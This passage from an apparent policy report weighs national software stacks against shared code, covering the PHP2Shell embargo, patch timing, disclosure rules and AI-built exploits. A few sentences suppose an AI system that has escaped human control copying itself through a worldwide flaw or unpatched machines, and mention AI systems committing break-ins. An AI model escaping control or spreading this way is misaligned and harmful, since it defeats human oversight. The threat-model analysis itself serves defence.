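A more serious case came in April 2026, when the South Korean company Theori disclosed Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that had affected almost every major version since 2017, according to Help Net Security's *Nine-year-old Linux kernel flaw enables reliable local privilege escalation*. The Chinese security company Antiy writes that a script of less than 800 bytes lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine. An attacker needs some access first, so Copy Fail could not have started a worm by itself. But *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail)*, a notice from the Guangzhou university HKUST(GZ), lists openEuler, China's replacement for foreign systems, as affected alongside American and German ones.

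European alternatives also rely on shared software. Nextcloud, a German product that public bodies use instead of American cloud services, is written in PHP, in which researchers found two critical flaws in October.

Code shared between stacks reduces the benefit of separating them. Suppose that 2 of the 5 percentage points of yearly risk come from code that all four stacks contain. A flaw in that code affects every bloc, so the chance of a worldwide failure is about 2%. That is more than 3,000 times the chance with fully separate stacks, but less than half the 5% chance with a single stack. If thinner defence also raises each bloc's total risk to 10%, the split is worth it only if a worldwide failure does more than about 2.7 times the harm of four separate bloc failures. Without shared code, the threshold would be twice the harm.

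A country can avoid more of the flaws in shared software by writing more of its own code, as Huawei did when it dropped Linux from its newest phones. But few countries have a company that could do this, and foreign researchers don't help find flaws in code that nobody else uses. Theori found the flaw in openEuler without studying openEuler, because it was in code that other systems also use.

### Three failures that crossed borders

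On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers. This was an accident, but an attack through a popular product could affect an airport or a hospital in much the same way. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was far wider than that share suggests because many CrowdStrike customers run critical services.

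China largely escaped the global tech outage. Few organisations there would buy security software from an American company that had been outspoken about cyber threats from Beijing, and Chinese companies dominate the country's cloud market, according to BBC's *How China swerved worst of global tech meltdown*. Most of the disruption in China was at foreign organisations, such as international hotel chains whose guests could not check in. Global Times, a state newspaper, called technological self-sufficiency "a protective shield".

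Not using CrowdStrike's product protected computers from the outage, but that is poor evidence that domestic products are safer. More than 99% of the world's Windows machines were unaffected, and most of them were outside China. A German hospital could have had the same protection by buying from one of CrowdStrike's American competitors. If a dominant Chinese security company had sent out the faulty update, China would presumably have suffered and almost everyone else would have been fine.

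Seven years earlier, China was among the countries worst hit by the WannaCry worm, which its national firewall failed to keep out. China's emergency response centre said that half of the infected addresses were in the country by 14 May 2017 (Global Voices, *Why is China Home to Half of the Computers Infected With WannaCry*, 2017). The worm used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in March. An engineer in Beijing said that pirated copies could not get the patch and that most Chinese victims were unlicensed users (Mcdonald, *China's fondness for pirated software raises risks in attack*, 2017). An industry group put the share of Chinese computers with unlicensed software at about 70%, compared with 18–22% in the United States, Japan, Germany and Britain.

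That group represents companies that sell licences, and a licence alone did not protect users. Britain's National Audit Office reported the health service's finding that every infected organisation in the service had been running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Still, many Chinese users had no easy way to patch. They depended on a foreign product as much as anyone else did, but without the usual support.

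The NotPetya attack of June 2017 spread through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that about 80% of the country's businesses used, many of them to file taxes. Cisco Talos, the research team of an American network company, investigated with the maker's help and found that attackers had stolen an administrator's login and hidden a back door in three updates between April and June. On 27 June they redirected the update server's traffic to their own machine, and for a little over three hours they sent customers a program that scrambled their disks beyond recovery. Every infection that Talos traced to its source began with M.E.Doc's update system, and Ukrainian police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies.

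M.E.Doc was very well suited to an attack on Ukraine in particular, because it ran almost entirely in Ukraine and at companies that did business there. A flaw in Windows would have hit the attacker's friends as well as enemies. The back door also sent the attackers each company's registration number, so they could tell whose computers they had.

According to CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, NotPetya also spread within companies using the Windows exploit that WannaCry had used, and it reached the foreign offices of multinational companies through their internal networks. The attackers exploited Ukrainian companies' dependence on both a national software monoculture and a global one, Windows. Replacing Windows would have removed only the global route. Attackers can also spread malicious updates through American suppliers, as they did with SolarWinds in 2020, but those suppliers' customers are spread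 over many countries.

### When the supplier leaves

Sanctions and boycotts can put a whole country in the position of China's pirate users. Microsoft stopped new sales in Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Within three months, Russian searches for ways to activate Windows 10 had risen by as much as 250%, and in June searches for free copies of Excel rose by 650%, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Demand Spikes for Pirated Microsoft Windows* (2022). People who search don't always install what they find, but criminals noticed the demand. According to the Russian security company F.A.C.C.T., as reported by www1.ru (2024), attackers hid malware in cracked copies of programs from companies that had left Russia, and businesses across the country had been downloading them since late 2023.

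Iran has been in this situation for much longer. Alp Toker, who heads the internet monitoring group NetBlocks, told WHMI (2026) that embargoes force Iranians to rely on pirated software, which often contains hidden vulnerabilities. He also blamed Iran's own internet restrictions for keeping out security tools. Payande and Charkameh add that sanctioned countries have trouble getting patches.

Russia has been trying to replace foreign software, but progress has been slow. The Record reported an estimate that up to 90% of corporate clients were still using Microsoft products in 2023, when the company stopped renewing Russian companies' licences. President Putin had ordered an end to Western software by January 2025, but state companies were still using Microsoft Office weeks before the deadline, according to Meduza (2024). One industry manager compared the change to swapping a Mercedes for a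 Lada.

By the end of 2025, domestic products made up about 69% of the programs in Russia's regional governments and 76% in its federal agencies and state companies, according to figures from the government's own project cited in *Russia is stripping out foreign-made software* (Aris, 2026). In key industries, only about half of organisations had moved their core systems to domestic software. Russia had also lost workers who could have sped up the change. At least 100,000 IT workers had left by December 2022, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which makes the assumption of thinner defence realistic in Russia's case.

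A country that has already lost its suppliers is probably safer with its own software than with foreign software that nobody patches. The case for its own software is much weaker if it still has its suppliers, because the foreign software gets regular patches. Such a country could reasonably prepare for a cut-off by running a second system in part of its government, with staff who know how to maintain it. That comes close to the rule Geer and colleagues proposed, and the country could keep using the better product in the meantime.

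Preparing on a larger scale is expensive. Aris cites an estimate that removing Chinese suppliers from 18 critical sectors would cost the European Union €367.8 billion over five years. The figure may well be too high, because it comes from KPMG and the chamber that represents Chinese companies in the EU, and those companies would lose business.

### Flaws in the replacements

TrueConf, a Russian video-conferencing system that organisations run on their own servers, has had more public scrutiny than most replacements. The company patched three serious flaws on 27 August 2025. By mid-September a pro-Ukrainian group called PhantomCore was combining them to take over servers in Russia, although nobody had published an exploit. The Hacker News (2026) reports that researchers at the Russian security company Positive Technologies concluded that the group deliberately searches for flaws in domestic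 software.

The group, which other researchers call Head Mare, later used another pair of flaws. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Head Mare APT Group exploits vulnerabilities in unpatched TrueConf server* (2026) found them in every server version released since 2022. After breaking into a server, the attackers replaced the installer it offers to people joining a meeting. Guests who accepted the "update" also installed malware, even if their own organisations didn't run a TrueConf server. TrueConf released a fix on 18 June 2026.

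The product's foreign users were also exposed. Check Point Research's *Operation TrueChaos* (2026) describes attackers using a previously unknown flaw in the product's updater to attack governments in Southeast Asia. In August the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned federal agencies about the flaws Head Mare had used, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Exploited TrueConf Vulnerabilities*.

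These attacks show that attackers can still reach people who use domestic software. They don't show that TrueConf is less secure than Zoom or Microsoft Teams, which have also had serious flaws. The war gives Ukraine's supporters a reason to study Russian software that most hackers would ignore.

www1.ru's *Data at Risk* (2026) reports that an audit of more than 1,200 Russian Android apps found high or critical flaws in 84% of them, often because they stored keys and user data insecurely. Without the same audit of foreign apps, this doesn't show that Russian apps are worse. In financial apps, the number of the most dangerous flaws had grown almost tenfold in three years, to 1,921, though part of the growth may come from better tools for finding flaws.

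Europe's replacements have no comparable record, partly because few organisations have switched and partly because fewer enemies have had a reason to look.

### How AI shifts the balance

Rarity used to give software some protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each hijacked computer is worth $100 to a criminal gang, and that finding and exploiting a new flaw costs $1 million in expert work. A product on a million computers is well worth attacking, but a product on 5,000 would bring in at most $500,000, so the gang leaves it alone. If AI cuts the cost to $10,000, the smaller product becomes worth attacking too, because it could bring in up to 50 times the cost.

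This weakens the case for small national stacks, though obscurity never gave much protection against foreign governments, which don't need spying to pay for itself. PhantomCore's work on TrueConf suggests that, even before the autumn wave, a determined group could study a national product without public exploits.

The makers of small products can also use AI to search their own code. In June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews, Chinese security companies presented TuLongFeng, an AI agent that looks for vulnerabilities and simulates break-ins, and a group of companies and state-backed bodies launched Rock Shield, an effort to make domestic programs work together. But not every country can get a strong enough model, and even with one, a company with ten engineers could easily find many more flaws than it has time to fix.

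AI may also make it cheaper for a country to build its own software. Much old software is written in C, which makes it easy to introduce memory errors like the one behind Wallbleed, the leak in China's firewall. AI can translate such programs into newer languages that prevent most of these errors. If it does this reliably, a small country could maintain software that once needed a large company, and Schneier's objection about the cost of diversity would be much weaker. The translated programs would still need testing, because even a faithful translation can carry over logic errors.

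However, countries that write their own software cheaply may still end up with the same flaws. In a 1980s experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities separately write 27 versions of one program from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, because people find the same parts of a problem hard. AI could make this worse. If Europe, India and Brazil all used the same model to write their operating systems, it could put the same flaw in all three.

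Software diversity would be most valuable for preventing an AI disaster, because a system that had escaped human control could use one worldwide flaw to copy itself almost everywhere. Such a simultaneous failure might do far more than twice the harm of separate ones. But a system able to find new flaws quickly could attack each software stack in turn, so separate stacks would probably slow it down without stopping it. The more code the stacks shared, the less they would slow it.

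### A fair test of national software

Cheap AI makes it possible to test whether domestic products are less secure than foreign ones. Independent researchers could give one model the same budget to examine similar products, such as TrueConf and Zoom, or openEuler, Astra Linux and Red Hat's system. They would privately tell the makers about any flaws an attacker could really use, then count those flaws. This would be a better comparison than counting publicly known flaws, because researchers search popular products harder. If the domestic products had about as many usable flaws as the foreign ones, a country could gain diversity without much loss of security. If they had twice as many or more, the last column of the table would be the better guide.

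Measuring independence is easier, because Russia's state database lists affected domestic products next to foreign ones. Researchers could calculate what share of the serious flaws in Astra Linux or RED OS also appears in Western systems. The higher that share, the less protection the Russian systems give against a worldwide failure.

Neither measure would show whether organisations with domestic software suffer fewer break-ins. Russia's regional governments have probably replaced foreign products at different speeds, so someone with access to their incident records could check whether the faster ones were hacked less. The study would have to analyse regions near Ukraine separately, because they attract more attacks, and record which product each attacker came in through. It would also have to distinguish foreign programs that still get patches from those that don't, since break-in rates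 should differ most between these two groups.

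## How fragmentation affects the patching of software flaws

Even a country that builds its own software needs patches from abroad, because most national systems contain open-source code that people elsewhere maintain. Someone has to find each flaw, fix it and get the fix onto every affected machine before attackers use it, and the people who do this usually work in several countries. AI can now produce a working exploit within a day of a flaw becoming public, so delays in working across borders are more dangerous than they used to be. These delays mainly increase the risk of cyberattack, although an AI system that had escaped human control could also spread through unpatched machines.

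### From private report to installed patch

Much of the software industry practices coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and keeps it secret while the maker prepares a patch, a period called the embargo. Both then publish on an agreed date. Publishing immediately would let attackers use the flaw before a patch existed, while never publishing would let makers ignore the report and leave users unaware that they had to update.

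An embargo on disclosing a software flaw is usually only a promise. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns volunteers that GitHub's form for private reports, which many open-source projects use, has no field for an embargo date, so they have to agree on the timetable with whoever found the flaw. Such promises are easier to keep between people who trust each other, and growing divisions between governments make that trust harder.

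The two PHP flaws of October 2026, which security researchers nicknamed PHP2Shell, crossed a border at nearly every step.

| Step | What happened with PHP | What could stop it at a border |
|---|---|---|
| Someone looks for flaws | A German government agency paid a French company to audit PHP in 2024, through an American non-profit | Limits on foreign testers or AI models |
| The finder tells the maker | Security companies and OpenAI reported the flaws privately in August 2026 | A law that sends reports to a government |
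| Trusted companies get the fix early | Large web hosts and software distributors prepared their updates | Exclusion of companies from rival countries |
| The flaw gets a number | PHP's developers issued two CVE numbers | Separate national numbering |
| The maker publishes the patch | Anyone could download it on 21 October | Sanctions, or a gateway that blocks the download |
| Owners install it | Millions of servers may have needed it | A rule that officials must approve foreign code first |

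### Ten weeks of secrecy

The most detailed history of the flaws is *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), from the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of the language's developers. It describes two related mistakes in how PHP handles memory. In the first, a request that hits PHP's memory limit at a particular moment leaves behind incomplete data, which PHP later treats as valid. An attacker who controls that data can run code on the server, and on one common setup can do so without logging in. In the second, a fatal error leaves PHP pointing at memory that belonged to an earlier request, and a later request can misuse that memory.

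A developer found the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024, while fixing another issue that the French auditors had reported. The security team drafted several fixes, but each risked breaking existing websites, opening a new way to crash servers, or forcing changes on many outside programmers. Nobody knew how to attack the flaw, and the team decided by consensus, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation now calls the delay "a structural failure".

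AI ended the delay when the security company Calif, which had begun an audit on 30 July 2026, reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same underlying mistake that day, and Wiz reported more ways to exploit it on 24 August. An OpenAI employee said Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, according to *PHP刚曝光的两个严重漏洞，让日本网站纷纷紧急维护* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews.

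This is a success for defenders but a problem for embargoes, because if three groups could find a way to attack the same old flaw within two weeks, a fourth could do so without telling anyone. The embargo lasted 71 days, and Amazon recorded the first attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the patches (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaw independently. As AI speeds up discovery, any border that lengthens an embargo also gives attackers more time to find the flaw themselves.

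### How word got out

News of the flaws began to leak at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, two days before the planned release, when their CVE numbers started circulating online. A forum user later admitted breaking the embargo by accident, unaware of any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies spread and helped others work on exploits, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

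PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day. They scheduled it for 14:00 UTC on 21 October and reserved the right to release it earlier if details came out (Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*). The patches arrived at 13:30 (Rijo, 2026, *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code*).

Earlier that day, Chainguard, an American company in the trusted circle that distributes ready-made software packages, had published packages with the fix on its own. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could now study the fix while every other user was still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of exploitation justified the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, finds those reports unconvincing. Amazon's record of the 17 October attempt partly supports Lorenc,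 since at least one attacker already seemed to know about the flaw. But Chainguard protected its own customers a few hours sooner by putting everyone else at greater risk.

These leaks came from mistakes and from a disagreement inside the circle, and nothing suggests that a hostile government caused them. This supports one argument for fragmentation, that small circles keep secrets better. If each company that learns of a flaw has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 50 companies (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and under 10% with ten. But the companies left out of the smaller circle, and the people who depend on them, can't start work until release day.

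Even so, Whittaker thinks coordinated disclosure worked, because the biggest web hosts were ready and the expected mass break-ins didn't happen. Whittaker also thinks defenders were lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit.

### How a patch reveals the flaw

Attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch, without a leak. Suppose a program copies a visitor's message into a space that holds 100 characters without checking the message's length. The patch adds a line that rejects longer messages. An attacker who compares the old and new versions sees the new length check, guesses that longer messages cause trouble, and sends one to servers that still run the old version. In a large program, this comparison used to take an expert days or weeks because most changes in an update are unrelated to security.

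Software can now do the comparison, and exploit_agent, which Google described in November 2026, also writes and launches the exploit. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google found exploit_agent on an unprotected server, along with data taken from victims and scripts for removing back doors left by rival attackers. Two months earlier, Google had not seen attackers use a fully automatic system of this kind.

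Google thinks attackers may now prefer patched flaws to unknown ones. A search for an unknown flaw may never find one, but a patch proves that a flaw exists and shows roughly where it is. The operator of exploit_agent used several leading commercial models and others that ran on local machines, so no single AI company could have stopped the system by closing an account.

### The cost of waiting two weeks

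In August 2026, attackers were exploiting two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages printers, before the public knew about them. Security researchers used AI to build working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably used AI-written exploits hit hundreds of organisations. Riley reports that in one case the attackers gained control of the whole network within minutes of getting in.

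A bloc that received the patch two weeks late would have faced that campaign for ten days without a fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bloc has 100,000 vulnerable servers and that, once a patch is available, their owners patch half of the remaining ones each week. From day four, attackers have the same small chance each day of breaking into any unpatched server. The number of break-ins then depends on the daily number of unpatched servers, added up from day four on.

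- **With the patch on day 0**, the total from day four onwards is 100,000 × (7 / ln 2) × 2^(−4/7), or about 680,000 server-days.
- **With the patch on day 14**, it is 100,000 × 10 for the ten days of waiting, plus 100,000 × (7 / ln 2) afterwards, or about 2 million.

The delay roughly triples the number of break-ins. If the attackers instead reached every unpatched server on day four, they would break into about 67,000 servers in the first bloc and all 100,000 in the second. In both cases, the waiting bloc can reduce the harm from the delay by taking servers offline or filtering suspicious requests.

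The PHP flaws give a real timetable for such a delay, though a milder one.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October | The CVE numbers leak, and OffSeq's decoy servers receive a suspicious request about seven hours later |
| 21 October | PHP's developers publish the patches, and mass attempts soon follow |
| 28 October | Researchers report that attackers have compromised 24 firewalls |
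| 4 November | A bloc with a two-week delay would get the patch |

The security company OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) covers a small network of decoys that could only record attempts. The decoys logged suspicious requests from nine addresses in the first 48 hours. The firewall campaign did real damage. According to Arghire's *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* (2026), attackers combined the PHP flaws with another flaw to take full control of the devices, two of which belonged to a body affiliated with the US government. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) reports targets in four countries.

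That is a small toll for a flaw in software behind most of the web. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asked in December whether the industry had overreacted to "Black October". The low toll doesn't settle this, because the emergency updates and closures may have kept it low. A bloc that had to wait would have been safest keeping its PHP websites offline until 4 November.

### The patch crossed borders, but many owners could not use it

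Once the PHP fix was public, national borders hardly slowed its spread. Less than two hours after the patches came out, a Chinese business news site reported that Tencent Cloud, a large Chinese hosting company, had told customers to update (每经网's *腾讯云发布PHP“php2shell”远程代码执行漏洞风险通告* (2026)). By the next afternoon, China's national cybersecurity notification centre was sending users to the patches on PHP's own website (国家网络安全通报中心's *PHP远程代码执行高危漏洞预警* (2026)). Britain's NCSC had told organisations to prepare to update immediately (*Critical security issue affecting PHP*). China's national firewall is partly meant to block foreign websites, but Chinese authorities wanted this foreign code installed quickly.

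Other obstacles mattered more. The official patches covered only PHP 8.2 and later, while about 27% of PHP websites ran PHP 7 and about 8% ran PHP 5, according to figures that 杨 cites. Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch, Greig reports. Some owners had to find out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). In Japan, where 92% of websites use PHP, the prime minister personally urged site managers to patch, and the art site pixiv and several games closed for maintenance.

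PHP's developers were also short of time. Another flaw that let attackers run code on a server became public on 23 October, two days after the patches, and the developers were still preparing the fix on 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Earlier, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) had reported that what seems to be the same flaw would not get an emergency patch. By then, users everywhere had waited nearly four weeks, twice as long as in the example above, and no government had caused the delay.

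Open-source patches would spread across a divided internet more easily than closed-source ones, because anyone may copy them. A company that sells closed software can refuse to supply a whole country, as Microsoft did when it stopped new sales in Russia. A national gateway that admits only approved traffic can also block update servers by accident. And a government that no longer trusts foreign code may want to inspect each update, which could easily take two weeks.

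### Governments that want to know first

The embargo is more fragile than the public release, and governments have already begun to change it. China's rules on vulnerabilities, which took effect on 1 September 2021, require a company that learns of a flaw in its own product to report it to the industry ministry within two days. The government can therefore learn of a flaw weeks before users have a patch. The rules also forbid giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker, and publishing programs built to exploit flaws.

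The ministry soon showed that it expected cooperation. On 24 November 2021 a member of Alibaba Cloud's security team privately told the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that millions of programs use to keep records. This was ordinary coordinated disclosure, and the rules allowed it. But the ministry learned of the flaw from others only on 9 December, as the flaw was becoming public. It then suspended Alibaba Cloud from its threat-sharing partnership for six months. Alibaba Cloud said it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was.

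The rules could help China's defenders, who would hear about flaws in products they rely on. But the ministry may share the reports with government hackers. A 2023 report from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced a route by which flaw reports could reach bodies tied to China's security ministry. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the rules explained why Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. The increase did come after the rules took effect, but hackers in other countries were also using more of these flaws, and defenders were getting better at detecting their use.

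The United States keeps some flaws secret too. The WannaCry worm of 2017 used an exploit stolen from the National Security Agency, which had kept the underlying Windows flaw secret until the theft. The US government has a process for deciding which of the flaws it finds to disclose, but it doesn't require companies to report every flaw they learn about.

### Early warnings shrink

Microsoft runs a programme that gives security companies details of flaws before it publishes the patches, so that their products can block attacks from the first day. In July 2025 hackers, including some that Microsoft linked to China, broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Some members of the programme had received details of the flaws in late June, and Microsoft saw the first attempts to exploit them on 7 July, the day before it released patches.

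In 2025 Microsoft investigated whether a member of its program for sharing flaws with security companies before patches are released had leaked details of flaws in SharePoint. In August it said that companies in countries that require them to report flaws to their governments, including China, would no longer receive sample exploit code in advance, and would instead get a written description when the patch came out. Nobody has shown publicly that a Chinese member was the source. A researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin that May, so other people knew about the flaws too.

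This episode shows how fragmentation can slow patching without anyone blocking a patch. One government demands early notice of flaws, foreign companies respond by telling that country's companies less, and its defenders start work later. The same could have happened with the PHP embargo. If a Chinese company whose own products contained PHP had learned of the flaws on 11 August, it would have had to tell the ministry by 13 August, 69 days before the patch. PHP's developers would have had good reason to leave such companies out, even though the number of websites they host was a good reason to include them.

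The European Union has a milder version. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report serious security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the team normally passes them on to its counterparts in other member states.

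Europe's rules cover only flaws that attackers already use, not every flaw as China's do, so a European report gives governments much less of an advantage. But it still gives more people details of unpatched flaws, and in 2023 more than 50 security experts warned that this would create a tempting target for spies. The European law lets authorities delay passing on sensitive reports in exceptional cases, but it is too new to have a track record.

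A company that sells software worldwide may soon have to report the same flaw to several governments on different timetables. If India, Brazil and others copied China's reporting rule, anyone who told a company about a flaw would also be telling many governments. Companies might then hear about fewer flaws, because the people who found them would sell them or keep quiet.

### One numbering system or several

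The CVE system, which assigns shared numbers to known software flaws, began in 1999. The American non-profit MITRE runs it with US government money. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract would end the next day, and the US cybersecurity agency extended it for 11 months just before it expired. If the contract had lapsed, existing numbers would have remained, but the supply of new ones would have become unreliable.

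Europeans responded by building alternatives. The EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025, and Luxembourg's response centre started GCVE, a system in which organisations can number flaws without a central authority. Neither has replaced CVE. The PHP flaw CVE-2025-6491 appears as GCVE-0-2025-6491 in the database of GCVE (2025), which still lists PHP as the issuer under MITRE's authority. Because GCVE changed the prefix but kept the number, people can match records between the two systems without a translation table.

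Tencent and China's notification centre used the same CVE numbers in their October 2026 alerts about PHP flaws, as did Japan's response team in JPCERT/CC's *PHPにおける複数の脆弱性（CVE-2026-109618、CVE-2026-109619）に関する注意喚起* (2026).

A national database can also cause harm if it publishes some flaws late. China's security ministry oversees the country's database. In 2017 the American company Recorded Future found that this database usually published flaws faster than its American counterpart but was slower to publish some that Chinese hackers were using. After the study, the database's operators changed the original publication dates of more than 200 entries. A country that relied only on this database would sometimes have been the last to learn about the flaws that mattered most. A second database is therefore useful as a backup, especially if nobody relies on it alone.

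The volume of flaws may strain the shared system more than politics does. The PHP flaws had ID numbers above 109,000, while the system published about 48,000 flaws in all of 2025. Organisations reserve these numbers in blocks, so they don't show how many flaws there were. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found a real change in pace, and any government that wanted to run a full rival system would have to keep up.

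### Who gets the tools that find flaws

Project Glasswing, which gave defenders early access to Anthropic's Mythos, excluded Chinese and Russian companies and had no known African members in June. But along with large American firms, it included the Linux Foundation, whose members' code runs in every country.

The effects of access are spread more evenly than a count of members by country suggests, because a flaw fixed in shared code is fixed for everyone who updates. Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, helped the PHP Foundation scan PHP with Mythos. A website in Lagos or Chengdu could install the resulting fixes as soon as a website in California could. The scan was not enough by itself, since the foundation credits reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with showing how serious the memory flaws were.

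No American company will scan a Chinese company's accounting program for flaws, and shared fixes reach closed products like this only through the open-source code they contain. Excluded countries therefore have a reason to want their own models, and Chinese companies have built flaw-finding agents. China's draft export rules and June's US order against Anthropic both treat these tools as dangerous exports. If the two governments keep doing so, software maintainers elsewhere will find fewer flaws, while attackers use whichever models they can get.

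Besides finding flaws, security teams have to sort through the reports they receive. According to the PHP Foundation, the PHP security team published 15 CVEs between 1 July and 21 October, but it also had to check over 100 reports that were wrong, repeated known flaws or described problems that nobody could reproduce.

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is an example of digital sovereignty that helps patching. It exists to strengthen open-source software that Germany depends on, and it paid for the 2024 PHP audit. The audit improved code that Germany shares with its rivals, and it found the first sign of a flaw that threatened German servers.

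### Patches that break things

Patching quickly can also cause outages. James Lindsay of the Council on Foreign Relations blamed rushed patching for the November 2026 outages at Microsoft 365, two large airlines and other organisations. If every country installs the same update on the same day, a mistake in it affects all of them at once, as happened to CrowdStrike's customers in 2024. If blocs patched on separate schedules, one could discover the mistake before the others installed the update.

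PHP's developers faced the same choice. They delayed their fix for two years, largely because they feared that a bad one would break websites, and the flaw remained until AI found a way to exploit it.

Waiting to install a patch is worth it only if the delay adds little risk of a break-in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs a hospital $1 million, and that a break-in would cost $5 million. Waiting until others have tested the patch saves $10,000 on average, but it loses money overall if it raises the chance of a break-in by more than 0.2 percentage points. Waiting a day might stay below that, but waiting two weeks during a campaign like the one against PaperCut probably wouldn't.

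Software makers can get most of the benefit of delaying patches without national schedules. Many already send an update to 1% of machines, watch for crashes for a few hours, and then send it to the rest. A national delay gives the same protection against a faulty patch but leaves everyone in the country exposed for longer. It also works only if other countries install the patch first and find its mistakes.

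It is also unclear whether separate national schedules would have prevented the November outages. Lindsay's explanation suggests that many organisations made their own mistakes in the same few weeks, rather than all being hit by one bad update. If so, the remedy is more time and more engineers. Separate schedules could help only by spreading out the rush, and attackers would not wait for the countries that patched later.

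### Measuring the delay

Internet scans could show whether borders slow patching. Companies that scan the internet can often see which version of PHP a server runs, so researchers could measure the share of servers still vulnerable in each country each day after 21 October. They would need to compare similar websites, since a country with many abandoned sites would look slow regardless of its government's policies. If Chinese and Russian servers were patched as fast as German ones, political borders would have had little effect on open-source patching. Closed-source products would need a separate test, which could start with Russian organisations that kept using Microsoft software after the company stopped renewing their licences.

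For domestic software, the useful measure is how long after the original patch the national version comes out. Anyone could use Russia's state vulnerability database to calculate this delay in days for systems such as Astra Linux, and to check whether it has grown since AI started producing exploits within a day.

The effect of China's 2021 rules is harder to test because the ministry doesn't publish the reports it receives. Researchers could compare flaws that Chinese companies reported with similar flaws that others reported, before and after September 2021. If, after that date, state hackers exploited the Chinese-reported flaws before a patch more often, but the other flaws showed no change, that would be strong evidence that the reports reach the hackers. If both groups changed equally, Microsoft's suspicion would look weaker.

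To show whether a different schedule would have helped in the November outages, the affected organisations would have to publish which change failed, when its maker released it and whether anyone else had already had trouble with it. A short delay would have helped if others had reported the problem days earlier, but a different national schedule would have made no difference if each organisation broke its own systems in its own way.

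## How fragmentation affects the sharing of incident reports

Patches cannot stop an attacker who has stolen a password, so defenders also depend on warnings from organisations that the same attacker has already hit. Since 2026, AI companies have also had to report break-ins by their own AI systems. These reports matter for preventing AI disasters as well as cyberattacks. A more divided internet could slow both kinds of reporting, but some of the worst delays so far have happened within one country or between allies.

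### What defenders send each other

An incident report may include the addresses an attack came from, samples of the malicious software, a description of the attackers' methods and the victims' names. The addresses and samples go out of date quickly, because an attacker can rent a new address within minutes and AI makes it easy to rewrite a program so that it no longer matches the sample. Descriptions of methods stay useful for longer, because an attacker who drops one method has to find another way in. Victims' names help police, but victims often want to keep them secret.

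Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) send incident reports directly to each other, and many know each other through FIRST. Industry groups pass warnings between member companies, and police exchange evidence through Interpol or under the Budapest Convention, which often takes months. Governments can also use a United Nations directory of contact points.

Fast warnings matter most when AI agents repeat an attack on many targets. Suppose they attack 2,400 organisations at a steady 100 an hour, and the first victim notices after two hours. If a warning reaches everyone two hours later, the agents have hit 400 organisations and the other 2,000 can still prepare. If the warning takes a day, it arrives after the last attack. Even a fast warning helps only if it describes something the attackers are still doing, so a list of the agents' addresses would be useless if they change every hour.

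There is little evidence on how many attacks such warnings prevent. In the closest measurement, published in 2022, Xander Bouwman and colleagues studied a coalition of more than 4,000 volunteers that had pooled suspicious web domains during the COVID-19 pandemic. Most of its list repeated what security companies already had. Existing detection services had identified 58% of the domains by the time the coalition listed them, but only about 25% of those related to the pandemic. Sharing therefore added most where the threat was new, but the study did not measure how many attacks the new warnings stopped.

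### The UN directory

Governments from every bloc helped build the UN directory, which lists officials that other states can contact about a cyber incident. In *Confidence-building measures* (2026), Samuele Dominioni of the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, traces the idea to 2013. The directory opened in May 2024, when 92 states had named a contact. UN staff test it by emailing the contacts and asking for a reply within 24 hours, and held the first simulation exercise in March 2025.

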